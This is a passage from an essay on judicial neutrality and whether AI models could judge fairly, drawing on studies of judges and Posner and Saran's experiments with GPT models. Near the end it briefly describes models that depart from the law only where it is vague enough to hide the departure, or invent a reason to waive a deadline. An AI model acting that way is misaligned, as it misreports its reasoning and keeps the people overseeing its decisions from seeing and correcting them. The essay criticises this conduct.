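Sonia Sotomayor took a more optimistic view of experience in a 2001 lecture, before she joined the Supreme Court. She said she hoped that a "wise Latina woman" would more often than not reach a better conclusion than a white man who had not lived that life. At her 2009 confirmation hearing, she called the remark a rhetorical flourish that had fallen flat. Some evidence supports the broader point that experience affects judging. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared male and female U.S. appeals judges in 13 areas of law and found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where men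 were about 10 percentage points less likely to rule for the person alleging discrimination. Men were more likely to rule for that person when a woman sat with them. This suggests that a panel's makeup can change how its members vote, though it does not show which votes were right.

Experience may influence a judge's decisions by affecting which facts she notices. Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026) presents a paper that calls this ability judicial perception and argues that debates about AI in court have largely overlooked it. A judge who reads a model's summary of a case sees only the facts the model selected. If the summary omits that Ines was away the month the burn appeared, the judge's own experience of shared flats will not help her notice this.

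A single model cannot reproduce the mixed backgrounds of the judges on a court. A developer could tell nine copies to answer as nine different people, but all nine would rely on the same training to infer how those people think. Posner and Saran also point out that voters and politicians can influence a court by choosing its judges, and they doubt that people would accept judgment by a machine over which they had no similar influence. At present, the developer has the role closest to that of appointing judges.

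### Replies to the critics

Most legal questions are easy, which gives defenders of judicial neutrality a good answer to the broadest version of realism. If Ines signed a lease at £900 a month and paid £800, she owes £100 under any theory of judging. People seldom take such disputes to trial, and still fewer appeal them, so appeals make the law look far more uncertain than it is. Even the US Supreme Court, which mostly chooses questions on which lower courts have disagreed, often decides more than two-fifths of its cases unanimously.

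This reply limits the realists' claim more than it refutes it because, as Minow would point out, unanimous judges may share an assumption that nobody has examined. But it does show that the problem is limited for AI too. Most questions about deposits have an answer that a model can look up, and it would be foolish to add remarks about contested values when giving the filing deadline.

Another reply is that impartiality is a discipline that judges practise through duties such as hearing both sides and giving reasons, and that it doesn't require them to have no views. The critics often agree. Minow urged judges to seek out unfamiliar perspectives, and in the same 2001 lecture Sotomayor said that judges must keep checking when their sympathies are appropriate. The evidence that judges set their politics aside when reading a statute suggests the discipline can work.

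It is harder to say what this discipline would be in a model, since telling models to be fair has worked poorly. For now, people have to supply most of it, for example by hiding the parties' labels from the model and testing rival starting points.

The historian E. P. Thompson gave the best-known warning against abandoning the ideal. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) studies an English law of 1723 that made dozens of offences, including some kinds of poaching, punishable by death. Thompson, a Marxist, thought the law served the rich. But he concluded that rulers who claim to govern by law have to accept some real limits, because an openly partial law persuades nobody. He called the rule of law an "unqualified human good". The legal historian Morton Horwitz objected that the rule of law also lets shrewd and wealthy people use legal forms to their advantage.

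Both can be right, and Thompson's point matters more for developers. A company that declared neutrality impossible would have an excuse for any slant in its model. Researchers need some idea of what equal treatment would be to show that a model treats its maker's scandals too gently.

### Better or worse than a judge?

Posner and Saran ask whether models that follow the law as strictly as GPT-5 did in the car-accident experiment are becoming better or worse judges than people.

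The first argument for "better" is that an elected legislature decided Kansas should cap damages, and a judge who quietly avoids the cap replaces that decision with her own. She also makes the result depend on which judge the plaintiff gets. *Judge AI* cites a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. The researchers estimated that a program that predicted flight risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The program estimated a single risk and was not a language model, but the study shows that departing from a rule can be harmful as well as merciful.

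In November 2026, Zoe McCallum said she would rather be judged by Claude because it understands the law completely and its judgment does not vary with the time of day. Downes replies in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) that people sense differences between cases that they cannot name. They may well, but the person being judged cannot answer a reason that the judge cannot put into words.

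A perfectly formal model may be a worse judge than a human because legislators write rules in general terms and cannot foresee every case. A judge who follows a rule to an absurd result may defeat its purpose. Posner and Saran suggest that judges' departures from the rules help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. If so, such a model could endanger the rule of law. The judges' apparent mistake about the cap in the experiment, for example, may have been an early sign that the law was wrong. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. Fourteen state supreme courts have rejected similar caps.

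Posner and Saran also note that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as law students did. They take this as a sign that the model was a worse judge than the professionals, since few people would prefer students to professional judges. This is their weakest argument, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's remorse and still be worse at managing a trial, assessing a witness or knowing when a precedent has stopped making sense.

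How a judge departs from a rule matters as much as whether she does. The Kansas court rejected the cap openly, gave reasons and changed the law for everyone. The judges in the experiment helped one imaginary plaintiff, and most did not mention the cap's effect on her. Some weaker models avoided the cap too. Posner and Saran suggest that such a model may depart from the law only when the law is vague enough to hide the departure. They also point out that an AI judge that fully imitated human judges would decide like a realist while writing like a formalist, and they doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge.

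A model that decides claims should therefore follow the rule, say so when the result looks unjust, and send the case to a person with the authority to make an exception. Suppose a deposit scheme rejects claims made more than three months after a tenancy ends, and Ines files a day late because she was in hospital. A model that only applied the rule would reject her claim, and a model trained to imitate merciful judges might accept it by inventing a reason to count the days differently. It would be better to find the claim late, record why she missed the deadline and refer it to an adjudicator. This takes time, and an overworked adjudicator may approve whatever the model drafted. But it leaves a record of how often the deadline produces harsh results, which the scheme would need in order to change the deadline.

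An assistant advising Ines has an easier job, because it can't enforce or waive the deadline. It can tell her plainly that she is late and that the rule seems harsh in her case, and help her write to the scheme to ask for an exception.
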